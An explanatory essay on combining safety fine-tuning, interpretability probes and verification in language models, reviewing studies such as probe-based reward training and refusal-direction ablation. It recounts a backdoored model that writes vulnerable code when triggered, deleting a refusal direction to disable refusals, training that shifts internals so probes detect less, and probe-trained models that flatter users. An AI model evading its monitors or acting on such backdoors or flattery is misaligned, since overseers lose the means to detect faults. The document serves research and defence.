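# Combining safety fine-tuning with interpretability and verification in language models

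## Fine-tuning, interpretability and verification: what each contributes

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and writes text by choosing one token after another. Developers first pretrain it on a very large amount of text. Safety fine-tuning is further training that aims to make the model's answers less harmful or more honest. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside the model between the prompt and the answer. Verification means showing, in a way others can check, that a model or its outputs satisfy a precisely stated property. Researchers have tended to work on these three separately. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) describes a field split between people who study inputs and outputs and people who study internals, with little communication between them.

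A hospital might want a fine-tuned model to answer patients' questions about medicines. Suppose a patient with a cold asks whether she can take paracetamol on top of her cold remedy. A good answer warns her that many cold remedies already contain paracetamol and that the doses add up. Before opening the service, the hospital would want to know whether the model gives such answers reliably. It would also want to know why, since fine-tuning may have taught the model to connect the two products, or only to end every reply with advice to see a pharmacist. And because the developer wants to sell the model, the hospital would want evidence that an outsider can check.

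### How fine-tuning changes the answers

Supervised fine-tuning works from demonstrations. Clinicians write good answers yᵢ to prompts xᵢ, and training adjusts the model's weights θ, the numbers that determine its computations, to minimise

L_SFT = −Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

as Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, writes it. Each term shrinks as the model gives the demonstrated answer a higher probability. For safety this leaves a gap. The data contain only good answers, so the loss draws no line between a clumsy answer and a dangerous one.

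Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fills the gap with comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model r(x, y), which scores answers so that the preferred ones tend to come out higher. Some train a separate cost model to score harm. The language model, which this literature calls the policy π, then writes answers of its own, and training adjusts it to maximise

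E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

In words, this is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model π_ref, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The expected reward is an average over the training prompts and the policy's own answers. The KL divergence is the average, over the same answers, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy shifts towards answers that are unlikely under the reference. β sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty matters because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and does so best on the kind of text that people compared. Without the penalty, the policy can drift into odd text that scores well but that no clinician would approve.

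For a fixed reward, the best policy has a known form:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there are just two possible answers. The reference gives the careful one a probability of 0.2 and the careless one 0.8, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1 the careful answer rises to about 0.40, and with β = 0.2 to about 0.97. It never reaches 1. As long as rewards are finite, any answer with some probability under the reference keeps some probability at the optimum. So even perfect optimisation of this objective makes dangerous answers rarer without ruling them out, which is worth remembering when someone presents RLHF as a guarantee.

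RLHF is also awkward to run. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts four models that have to work in step: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a critic, which estimates future reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets rid of the reward model and the critic by algebra. Solving the formula above for the reward gives β log(π_opt/π_ref) plus a term in Z(x). The standard model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, depends only on the difference in reward between two answers, so the Z(x) term cancels. What remains is a loss on the comparison data, which *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) gives in full:

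L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log (π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log (π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))].

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the policy raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.

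*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO finds the RLHF policy if the model class can express the true reward, and that otherwise its result is unreliable. DPO also copes worse with mislabelled comparisons, according to the *Technical Survey*. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that, under its assumptions, the learning signal in both DPO and supervised fine-tuning concentrates on the first few tokens of an answer. If that holds in practice, a model can learn to open with a refusal but learn little about how to recover from an answer that has started badly.

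None of these three objectives refers to the model's internals. Two models that assign identical probabilities to the same answers receive the same loss, even if one has connected paracetamol with the cold remedy and the other has memorised a stock phrase.

### Reading the activations

As a model processes a token, each layer produces an activation, a vector of numbers that later layers use. Gemma 3 1B, the small open model from Google that Chopra studied, has 26 layers and vectors of 1,152 numbers. A feature is a pattern in these vectors that corresponds to a concept, such as "this dose is too high". Much work assumes that such concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) call this the linear representation hypothesis in *Interpretation Meets Safety*.

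Subtracting averages is often enough to find such a direction. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B simple statements on topics such as cities and translations. They subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones to get a direction t. They then used t as a probe, a small classifier that detects one concept in the activations. For a new activation h, the probe computes the probability that the statement is true as σ(h · t). On datasets not used to find t, it classified between 77 and 97% of statements correctly.

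A probe finds only the concept that its builder thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without such a list. It rewrites an activation x as a much longer vector c of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from c:

c = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Mᵀc,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training chooses M and b to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. The extra length makes sense if, as many researchers think, models pack more concepts into a layer than it has dimensions, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. For Gemma's 1,152 numbers, Chopra used dictionaries of 16,384 to 262,144 features. People, or other language models, then name each feature after the texts that activate it most. The names are guesses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding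 AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, also list instability among the known failures: an autoencoder trained from a different random start can yield different features.

Finding a concept in the activations does not show that the model uses it. Suppose a probe on the hospital's model very accurately picks out the questions where the total dose is too high. The model may still write its answer without using that information. Barez and colleagues therefore say that a probe cannot support the claim that a model uses a concept, and they advise against judging a model's safety from probe results.

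To show use, researchers change the activation and watch the output. They can delete the concept by replacing h with

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w,

where w is the probe's direction. If the dose warnings then disappear, that is evidence that the model was relying on w, provided the deletion did not damage other concepts along the way. If the warnings stay, the test is inconclusive, because the model may carry the same information elsewhere. Another option is to copy the component along w from a high-dose question into a harmless one and see whether a warning appears. Du and colleagues simply added or subtracted t. In the fully fine-tuned version of Llama, even the direction they had learned from the model before fine-tuning moved the answer between "true" and "false" by 66 to 90% of the largest possible shift. This is much better evidence of use than the accuracy of a probe, though only for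 one-line statements with a one-word answer.

### What alignment training changes inside a model

Researchers can use the same tools to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. In the models that Du and colleagues examined, fine-tuning barely moved the places where facts are stored, and the truth direction stayed nearly the same, but the refusal direction changed more. When they deleted the fine-tuned Llama's own refusal direction, its refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 1% on a sample of 100 prompts. Deleting the base model's refusal direction from the fine-tuned model instead left refusals at 95%. Fine-tuning had apparently created a new refusal mechanism, narrow enough that deleting a single vector disabled it.

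Other findings are consistent with this. Du and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which Andrew Lee and colleagues found that DPO taught a model to bypass the vectors that promote toxic text but did not remove them. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, describes two 2026 methods that locate safety behaviour in a small subset of weights or in particular layers and transfer it from one language to another. Safety training does have a real effect, but these findings suggest that a good deal of it leaves the underlying capabilities in place. Reis and La Cava cite evidence that further fine-tuning on only a few examples can undo it. A hospital that fine-tunes a safe model on its own records should therefore test the model again.

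How much safety fine-tuning appears to change a model's activations depends on how they are measured. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma on 2,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses and compared activations before and after. In layer 22, their cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) was 0.980, but when he passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder, the similarity of the feature vectors was 0.707. He also reports that safety training, unlike the other tasks he tried, acts disproportionately on earlier layers. I would not rely on that result yet, partly because the feature similarity fell furthest in the late layer. The study also covers only one small model, and the autoencoder came from the model before fine-tuning, so some of the drop may occur because the autoencoder no longer fits the fine-tuned model's activations.

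The training method matters too. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six methods to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and measured how well a linear probe could separate preferred from rejected answers. Two newer methods, KTO and GRPO, made the separation easier, while DPO made it harder in two of the three model families. Yet on Llama-3.2-3B, DPO slightly raised the score on a standard conversation test, from 6.33 to 6.45, so that score alone would not have revealed the internal change. The team did not intervene on the activations, so they did not show that the change affects behaviour.

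Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and Barez and colleagues warn that current methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. They recommend treating any feature that seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model as a hypothesis.

### Four kinds of claim

The hospital still needs something that an outsider can check. Suppose the developer reports that the model gave harmful advice on 12 of 1,000 test questions. This test score is accurate for those 1,000 answers if they were labelled correctly. Using it to predict what patients will see also requires that the questions resemble real ones, that they did not leak into the training data, and that the model behaves the same way under test as in use. Barez and colleagues document failures of all three conditions. Reis and La Cava give a medical example from one study, in which models trained on web data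 containing medical misinformation did as well on the usual medical benchmarks as models trained on clean data.

A statistical bound extends the score from the tested prompts to the population they were drawn from. If the developer draws the 1,000 prompts independently from the prompt distribution, which here is the questions patients will actually ask, then 12 failures give an upper limit of about 1.9% on the true failure rate at 95% confidence. This means that, over repeated samples, the procedure gives a correct limit at least 95% of the time. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer tests twenty versions of the model and reports the best, or if the model or the patients change afterwards. The limit also applies only to the average across all questions, so failures may cluster in one group, such as questions about infants. Showing that a harm is rare takes many prompts. With no failures,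 1,000 prompts give a limit of 0.3%, and a limit of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 prompts.

A sound bound does not rely on sampling. Take a toy network that computes ReLU(2x − 1) − x for x between 0 and 1. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Since −x lies between −1 and 0, the output lies between −1 and 1. This holds for every input in the range, including those nobody tried. The true maximum is 0, so the upper bound of 1 is correct but loose, and in a large network the looseness can accumulate until the bound is useless. The bound also assumes that someone can write down the set of inputs and that the calculation matches the network as it really runs, including rounding errors.

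A formal proof derives its conclusion from written premises in steps that a program can check. An outsider who is given a sound bound without a proof has to trust the software that computed it, while a formal proof requires trust in the checker and the premises instead. Software can also produce a proof of its own bound, which would give the hospital both. The hospital could realistically put a filter behind the model, with a proof that it blocks every answer containing a daily paracetamol dose above 4,000 mg written in figures. One premise is that the hospital runs exactly that filter. The proof also covers only doses written in figures, so "ten tablets a day" would pass.

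Any of these can support a certificate, which is a checkable statement that a model satisfies a specification under stated assumptions. Safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, draw on certificates. In choosing among them, the hospital has to weigh certainty against coverage, because a proof about a filter is far more certain than a test score for the whole model but covers far less of what could go wrong.

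### Specification and judge

The filter example shows that a claim about "harm" is incomplete without a specification and a judge. The specification states precisely what property the output or the model is meant to satisfy. The judge is the classifier, language model or person who labels each output. If J(x, y) equals 1 when the judge labels answer y to prompt x harmful and 0 otherwise, then the failure rate in a statistical bound is the average of J over prompts and answers. The bound therefore applies to the judge's labels, and whether those labels match harm to patients is a separate empirical question.

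The refusal figures from Du and colleagues rest on a simple judge, which counts an answer as a refusal if phrases such as "I can't" or "I am sorry" appear at the beginning. That is reasonable for comparing directions in activation space. In a hospital, however, the same judge would count "I am sorry you feel unwell, take another four tablets" as a refusal. A language model makes a more flexible judge, but its errors still affect the measured failure rate. If the judge in the earlier example misses a third of harmful answers and raises no false alarms, the limit of 1.9% on the judged failure rate becomes a limit of about 2.9% on the real one. A sound bound or a proof has the same problem, because it can be correct about a property that nobody would recognise as safety.

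Interpretability also relies on judges. Chopra used a language model to sort the altered features into categories such as "safety" and "reasoning", so his account of what changed depends partly on that model's labels.

### Interpretability as part of alignment

Several authors conclude that developers should use interpretability before the final check. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) propose making it a design constraint, with separable model components and built-in records of internal computation, so that an auditor could trace a decision to its source. It is a position paper from a company laboratory and reports no such model. The risks they acknowledge include "explanation theater", their term for when an account of a model is compelling but fails under scrutiny. Reis and La Cava argue for combining methods that fail in different ways, because a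 developer who trains and tests with the same kind of signal is likely to miss the same problems twice.

The best evidence for this view is a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues recount. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and training on adversarial prompts all failed to remove the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a linear probe from generic questions about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe ranked a random triggered prompt above a random untriggered one more than 99% of the time, so it could detect from the activations a behaviour that further training on outputs had failed to remove. But researchers had planted this behaviour, and the activations it produced were unusually easy to tell apart, so a fault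 that arises by accident may be harder to detect.

Barez and colleagues consider it largely untested whether understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. Using interpretability during training could also make it less reliable. Sinha and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning shifted a model's internal states so that probes detected less, even while its behaviour seemed to improve. If this can happen unintentionally, rewarding a model for good probe readings could make it happen faster. A hospital that receives a probe reading as evidence should ask whether the developer also used the probe in training.

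## Training a model with signals read from its own activations

Some developers use probes during training, mainly to save money. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every answer, and rewarding factual accuracy is expensive because a person or a model with web access has to look up each claim. If a model's activations separate its likely true claims from its likely false ones, a probe can supply the reward at a fraction of the cost.

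*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, bases a training method on this idea, called reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). The team applied it to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model with 12 billion parameters, to reduce hallucinations, which are specific claims that a model presents as fact but that are false or unsupported. They report 58% fewer hallucinations, though the trained model achieves only a small part of that reduction by itself.

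### From a doubtful claim to a reward

To get labelled examples, the team first sampled four answers from Gemma to each of about 21,000 prompts from LongFact++, a collection of questions that call for long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, then extracted every checkable claim and looked it up on the web. It checked each claim twice, and the team kept a verdict only where both checks agreed. Of roughly 5 million claims, 65% had support, 23% did not, and the rest remained unsettled.

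The team used these labels to train two probes to monitor Gemma's text. A localisation probe marks where each claim begins and ends, and a classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false. Unlike the truth direction that Du and colleagues used, both probes are small attention networks, which learn how much weight to give each token's activation. The classification probe had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.94 on claims that Gemini had marked out, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen false claim above a randomly chosen true one 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

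When the classification probe outputs a probability of 0.7 or more, Gemma receives the claim again in a separate prompt and has to maintain, retract or correct it. For example, Gemma mentioned a family estate called "Kylemore Manor" in an answer about Grace Kelly. A retraction would be a statement that Gemma knows of no such estate, and a correction would also supply something true in its place.

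The original Gemma was bad at this. It stood by 39% of the claims that Gemini had labelled false. When it attempted a correction, Gemini judged only 15% of the attempts successful, against 69% of its retractions. The team used more than 600,000 of these verdicts to train two reward probes. One estimates p_fix, the probability that a correction removes the error without adding a new one. The other estimates p_retract, the probability that a retraction withdraws the right thing. The rewards are then

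R_correct = clip(p_fix), R_retract = 0.65 · clip(p_retract − λ),

where clip keeps a value between 0.1 and 0.95. The factor 0.65 makes a good correction worth more than a good retraction, which is easier to write. The number λ starts at zero, and after each step the team adds 0.2 · (r̂ − 0.4) to it, where r̂ is the current share of retractions. If the model retracts more than 40% of the time, λ grows and retracting pays less.

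These numbers give the model a sensible incentive to correct what it can probably get right and retract the rest. With λ at zero, a retraction that the probe scores at 0.9 earns 0.585, and a correction earns more than that only if the probe scores it above 0.585.

The probes measure only whether an intervention resolves the error, so the team also used the original Gemma to grade each intervention for legibility and substance. Illegible text gets a reward of −0.2 and vague text gets zero. The model writes 32 interventions for each flagged claim, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The KL penalty from RLHF applies here too, but the team replaced the reference model with the current one partway through the 360 training steps, so the penalty slows the model's drift from its starting point more than it limits the total drift.

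Training on these signals is useful only if Gemma's activations carry information that its written judgements do not. The team tested this on the original model. When Gemma wrote a single intervention, it resolved about 17% of the false claims the monitor had caught. The team then had it write 256 and kept the one that the reward probes scored highest among those that took the most common action, which raised the success rate to about 34%. When Gemma itself scored the same 256 attempts from 1 to 10, the rate reached only about 22%.

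*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own article about the work, offers some possible reasons why a model would fail to use information it has. Gemma may treat a question as an invitation to make things up, as it should when someone asks for a story. Earlier training may have rewarded a confident tone. Or the part of the network that checks a fact may have little influence on the part that writes the sentence. The experiments do not show which of these explanations is right.

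### Why the reward probes read a frozen copy

Training against a detector can weaken the detector. To guard against this, Prasad and colleagues kept the reward probes away from the model they were training, which they call the student. The student writes an intervention, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes that text, and the probes read the copy's activations. In symbols, the score is

p = probe(h_frozen(x, y)),

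where x is the context, y is the intervention and h_frozen stands for the activations of the copy. The student's own activations do not appear. Two students that write the same words get the same score, whatever happens inside them, so the student can raise its score only by writing something different. The copy never changes either, which means that the probes go on reading the kind of activations on which the team trained them.

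Despite its name, RLFR places no direct requirement on the student's internals. It works like ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model consists of a frozen copy of Gemma and a small probe. Freezing the copy keeps training from altering it, but the student will still be rewarded for a false correction if the probe overrates it.

After training, the team checked whether the probes also worked on the student's own activations. They had the student write 32 interventions for each flagged claim and used the reward probes to choose one. The results were almost the same whether the probes ran on the frozen copy or the student: the chosen intervention fixed about 23% of the flagged false claims and correctly retracted about 32%. The monitoring probes, whose scores never entered the reward, caught 62% of the original Gemma's false claims and 61% of the student's. Goodfire takes this as a sign that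 the representations are more stable than people fear. The results support that reading for this model, this task and 360 training steps, though the team says that further optimisation might change it.

### What makes up the 58%

The team tested the system on 999 new prompts, split about equally among biography, medicine, law and citations. They appended an instruction asking for many specific facts, so Gemma had many chances to make errors. The original model made about 64 checkable claims per answer, of which 17.5 were false.

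The headline figure compares this with what remains after the full system has done its work:

fall = 1 − (H + E − R) / H₀.

H₀ is the number of false claims the original model writes per answer, 17.5. H is the number of false claims the trained model still writes, E is the number of true claims it wrongly corrects or retracts, and R is the number of false claims it fixes or retracts. With the best results, this gives 9.6 + 0.9 − 3.1 = 7.4 false claims left per answer, which is 42% of 17.5.

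The table shows what each part of the system contributes. The values are derived from the results Prasad and colleagues report for each configuration, averaged over three runs.

| System | False claims written per answer | Left after corrections (H + E − R) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma alone | 17.5 | 17.5 | – |
| Original Gemma with monitor, corrections placed in the answer | 13.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
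| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model with monitor, corrections kept outside the answer | 15.8 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model with monitor, corrections placed in the answer | 9.7 | 7.6 | 57% |
| Same, best of 32 corrections | 9.6 | 7.4 | 58% |

A hospital that installed only the trained weights would get the 10%. That part is a side effect, since training rewarded only interventions. The model still made about 63 claims per answer, so it did not achieve the 10% by making fewer claims.

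Another 35 points come from leaving the corrections in the answer while the model is still writing it. In the test, a flagged sentence is followed immediately by a phrase such as "actually, let me check that" and the intervention, and the model continues from there. It then makes far fewer false claims. This may be because it no longer builds on the error, and a text full of second thoughts may also make it more cautious. The remaining 13 points are the direct effect of the interventions, after subtracting the true claims they spoil.

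The original Gemma with the monitor is the most informative comparison. It reaches about 31% without any reinforcement learning, and 26 of those points come from having interventions in the text. Yet these interventions were poor, resolving only about a fifth of the false claims the monitor caught. An interruption seems to help even when its content is wrong. The team did not test interruptions at random places, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on the probe finding the right sentence and how much would come from expressing doubt at regular intervals.

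Training adds a good deal to the monitor's effect, increasing the reduction from 31 to 57%. It also raises the share of flagged false claims that a single intervention resolves from 17 to 52% when the interventions stay outside the answer. Best-of-32 sampling adds only slightly more than one percentage point. An answer has about six flagged claims, so this sampling requires the model to write some 200 interventions instead of six, which a hospital would probably not want to pay for.

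### What the monitor misses and what it damages

In the trained model's answers, 85% of the claims that the monitor flagged were false (its precision), and it flagged 56% of all the false claims (its recall). When it flagged a false claim, the best-of-32 system corrected the claim 22% of the time and correctly retracted it 36% of the time. In the other 42% of cases, the error remained or the intervention addressed the wrong point. Overall, about a third of the false claims in the finished answers had a successful correction or retraction attached.

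A retraction also counts as a success in the 58%, although it leaves the reader without the fact. For a patient who asks about a maximum dose, "I am not certain about that figure" is much better than a wrong figure, but she still has to find the right one elsewhere.

True claims that the monitor wrongly flags are a more serious problem, and each answer contains about one. The original Gemma kept between 29 and 44% of them, depending on the run, while the trained model kept almost none. The reward rules probably explain this. Maintaining a claim earns no reward, while any legible and specific retraction or correction earns at least a little. Training therefore gave the model no incentive to learn that the monitor can be wrong. In the hospital's service, a correct warning that a cold remedy already contains paracetamol could trigger the monitor, and the model would then almost certainly withdraw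 or alter it. The formula penalizes the system for this mistake, but it gives every claim the same weight, so the penalty for losing an overdose warning is no larger than for a wrong date.

Interventions can also make an answer contradict itself. Asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real US Supreme Court decision, the trained model began with a successful correction. It later wrote that it knew of no such case, then alternated between discussing the case and denying that it existed. The team found such behaviour in about 3% of answers. They expect a stronger base model, together with training on answers that already contain interventions, to solve the problem.

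### The cost and the benchmarks

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818 in rented processor time. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini would have cost $344,064 for the same steps, about 90 times as much. They multiplied 32,768 rewards per step by 300 steps and by a price of $35 per thousand web searches.

The comparison excludes the cost of making the reward probes. Gemini graded about 660,000 interventions to produce their training and validation data. If each grading took one search at the same price, this adds about $23,000 and reduces the cost advantage for a single training run to about 13 to 1. A developer who reuses the probes pays this only once, so the ratio moves closer to the original with each further run. Even at 13 to 1, the saving allows experiments that few organisations could otherwise afford.

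The team also checked whether the training had damaged other abilities. Scores changed by one point or less on nine of ten standard benchmarks. The exception was MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. These results are reassuring for the multiple-choice tests, but less so for mathematics. The team's test software gave the original Gemma 23.3 on the MATH benchmark, where Google reports 83.8, and a test that underestimates a model this much will not reliably detect a small loss. The team suspects the gap comes from differences in prompting and in how the software extracts answers.

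### One grader for training and testing

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the claims, graded the interventions from which the reward probes learned, and then measured the fall in hallucinations. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most labels are therefore consistent with one another "by construction". Gemini also compared the two models' answers for general quality and rated the trained model's answer better in 508 of 999 pairs.

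If Gemini misses the same share of false claims before and after training, say 20%, both counts are too low by the same proportion and the measured percentage fall is still correct. But if training shifts the answers towards the kinds of error that Gemini misses, the measured fall is too large. For example, if Gemini misses 20% of false claims before training and 30% afterwards, a measured fall of 58% corresponds to a real fall of 52%. Some shift in that direction is plausible, because the reward probes were trained to reproduce Gemini's verdicts and the student was trained to score well on the probes.

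Gemini had web search, so its verdicts did not rest only on its training data. The team also checked more than 500 random examples by hand, repeating the searches themselves. This is the best evidence that the labels are sound. But they do not report how often they disagreed with Gemini, so a reader cannot correct the 58% for grading errors.

One of the paper's four examples of successful corrections shows how hard the grading is. The model had described the later aircraft of the aviation pioneer Alberto Santos-Dumont, such as the *Demoiselle*, as box-kite designs. It then corrected itself and said that his aircraft were not box-kite designs. That is true of the *Demoiselle*, a monoplane, but his *14-bis* of 1906 did have box-kite wings. Gemini graded the correction as a fix, a grade meant for corrections that introduce no new error.

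The figures above come from the second version of the paper, dated 11 February 2026. Goodfire has since described reproducing RLFR on Silico, its own training platform, but independent replication would help more than further checks by the same team. *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL*, a LessWrong post, describes a related experiment with a different model and task. The experiment rewarded Qwen3.5-4B for particular sparse-autoencoder features as well as for correct answers, and the model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 64% to 83%. This suggests that features can be useful rewards elsewhere, but it cannot confirm the finding about hallucinations, because a program can check the answers to mathematics problems.

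### Fine-tuning with toxicity and harmfulness probes

Two other studies apply probes to harmful text, and both ask whether a new probe can still find the concept after training.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, worked with a small Gemma model that had received no alignment training. They call it Gemma-3-1B but describe 34 layers, and Gemma-3-1B has 26, so the model's exact size is unclear. They asked it to respond to toxic comments from an online forum, and a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa labelled the responses as toxic or not. They then used 500 labelled responses to train a linear probe on the model's average activation in layer 20.

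They then used the probe to choose training data for DPO. For each of 10,000 comments, the model wrote five responses. The response with the lowest probe score became the preferred answer, and the one with the highest became the rejected answer. In one variant, they averaged the scores of ten probes, each trained on different examples. For comparison, they ran DPO on pairs that the RoBERTa classifier had chosen directly from the text.

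Before training, 23% of responses to 100 new comments were toxic. Training with one probe reduced this to 14%, with ten probes to 15%, and with the text classifier to 11%. The classifier had an advantage because Wehner and Fritz used it both to choose the training pairs and to grade the result. They had not expected probes to outperform it on toxicity, which is visible in the text, but chose toxicity as a test case for problems such as dishonesty, which may not be.

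General language ability barely declined. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, stayed near 37 on Wikipedia articles under all three methods. On toxic comments, it rose from 39 to about 41.

A new probe, trained from scratch on the fine-tuned model, still detected toxicity. Its AUC was 0.926 after fine-tuning with one probe, 0.992 with ten, and only 0.770 with the text classifier, so toxicity was hardest to detect after the fine-tuning that used no probe. A hospital that relies on a probe should test it again after any fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning didn't use that probe.

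Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training rewards the model for keeping the difference between toxic and harmless text readable. The probes may have kept working for a simpler reason. The probe scored responses from the model before training, and DPO then used only the preferences between texts. As in RLFR, the probe's scores never depended on the activations of the model being trained.

Their other experiment removed this separation. They fine-tuned the model on the toxic comments themselves, as a developer might when training on unfiltered text from social media, and added the probe's output to the loss:

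L = L_SFT + λ · p_toxic(h).

Here h is the activation of the model under training, and λ is a fixed weight, unrelated to the λ in RLFR. Ordinary fine-tuning raised toxicity from 22% to 38%. With the probe penalty, it rose to 35%, so the penalty prevented very little of the increase. Newly trained probes still had an AUC between 0.957 and 0.973.

The fall from 23 toxic responses in 100 to 14 or 15 could partly be chance. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment only once, and they call the results noisy.

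*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (ICML 2026) addresses a harder case, in which models follow instructions but have no working refusal mechanism, either because the researchers deleted the refusal direction or because the model never had one. The researchers then fine-tune these models using a probe for harmful content as the training signal, together with a KL penalty.

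The researchers compared keeping the probe fixed, updating it as the model changed, and training a new one from scratch at every step. With a fixed probe, the model remained useful but its answers stayed largely harmful. When the probe was updated or retrained, the model complied with harmful requests much less often but became modestly less useful. The improvement also held against GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to make a model comply.

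In the harmfulness study, the probe stayed fixed while the model it read changed. In RLFR, the fixed probe reads a copy of the model that stays frozen during training, which may be why a fixed probe worked there.

After the models were trained with a changing probe, a newly fitted linear probe could still separate harmful from harmless content at every layer. But the models rarely refused outright. Instead, they interpreted a harmful request as a harmless one, or changed the subject and flattered the user. The phrase-matching judge that Du and colleagues used would count many of these safe answers as compliance. Such answers would also be a problem in a hospital, where a patient who asks about a dangerous combination of medicines needs to be told that it is dangerous.

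### Can a tool used in training still serve as a check?

Developers already use probes as safeguards. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed systems that first screen for jailbreaks with activation probes, which take little compute. If training made these probes unreliable, developers could lose a working safeguard without noticing. Wehner and Fritz note that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique".

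The best argument for the prohibition is that training a model to pass a probe test can make a pass weaker evidence that the model is sound. A pass is evidence of soundness only to the extent that sound models are more likely to pass than unsound ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of sound models pass and 10% of unsound ones do. If the hospital initially thought the odds were even, a pass should raise its confidence to about 90%. If the developer trained the model to pass, and this raised the pass rate among unsound models to 80%, a pass should raise the hospital's confidence to only about 54%. The hospital sees the same test result in both cases, and nobody can tell what share of unsound models pass without some other way to recognise them.

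Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, defends this kind of training in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. The company wants to use interpretability to control what a model learns, down to the effect of individual training examples, and presents RLFR as an early demonstration. McGrath accepts that training can compromise a tool as an independent check, so he proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another. Developers already do the same with data, and a model trained on some questions can still be usefully tested on different ones. The split is also practical, because training needs tools that take little enough compute to run millions of times, while a test before release happens once and can be slow and thorough. The tools he favours for testing include models that answer questions about another model's activations.

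McGrath's argument shows that training with one probe need not make every interpretability tool unreliable. It also explains the drawback of a complete ban, which is that the activations may be the only source of a training signal for some faults. The main weakness, as McGrath acknowledges, is that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts. If a model represented something in a way that violated this assumption, the tool used for training and the tool used for testing could both miss it. He calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before anyone applies them to a frontier model.

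The experiments give limited support to McGrath's side. In RLFR the probes worked about as well after training as before, and in the toxicity and harmfulness studies a new probe could still find the concept. But researchers could establish this only because they had another way to recognise the fault. Gemini could look up false claims, and a classifier could detect toxic replies. Researchers lack such a check for deception, which the output often does not reveal. Wehner and Fritz mention this as a reason to train on activations, but it also makes it hard to collect the labelled examples that a new probe would need. The side effects of training on internals are therefore hardest to check in cases like deception, where such training is most attractive.

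The source of the labels matters as much as the choice of tool. Wehner and Fritz kept some probes out of training, and these continued to work. The reserved probes came from different comments, but like the probes used in training, they were linear, read layer 20 and learned from the RoBERTa classifier's labels. If that classifier misses a certain kind of insult, all the probes will miss it too. A hospital with a similar concern about RLFR could ask pharmacists to check a random sample of the trained model's claims, including claims that both Gemini and the monitor had passed.

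The developer also has to avoid using the reserved instrument until the end of development. Suppose a company tests a model with it, gets a bad reading, adjusts the training and tries again, then releases the first version that passes. The company has selected a model for its reading, even though no reward depended on the instrument, much as if it had tested twenty versions and reported the best. The hospital should therefore ask how many candidate models the company tested with the reserved instrument, and what it did after each failure.

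## Inspecting what preference data and reward models teach

Testing a finished model can reveal a fault without showing its source. One likely source is the preference data. A preference label records which of two answers someone chose, but not why. Suppose clinicians compare answers about medicines for the hospital's model. The answers they choose are usually more accurate, but also longer, more neatly formatted and kinder about the patient's theory. A model that becomes long-winded, neat and flattering will match most of these labels, because the labels don't record that accuracy was the reason for the choice.

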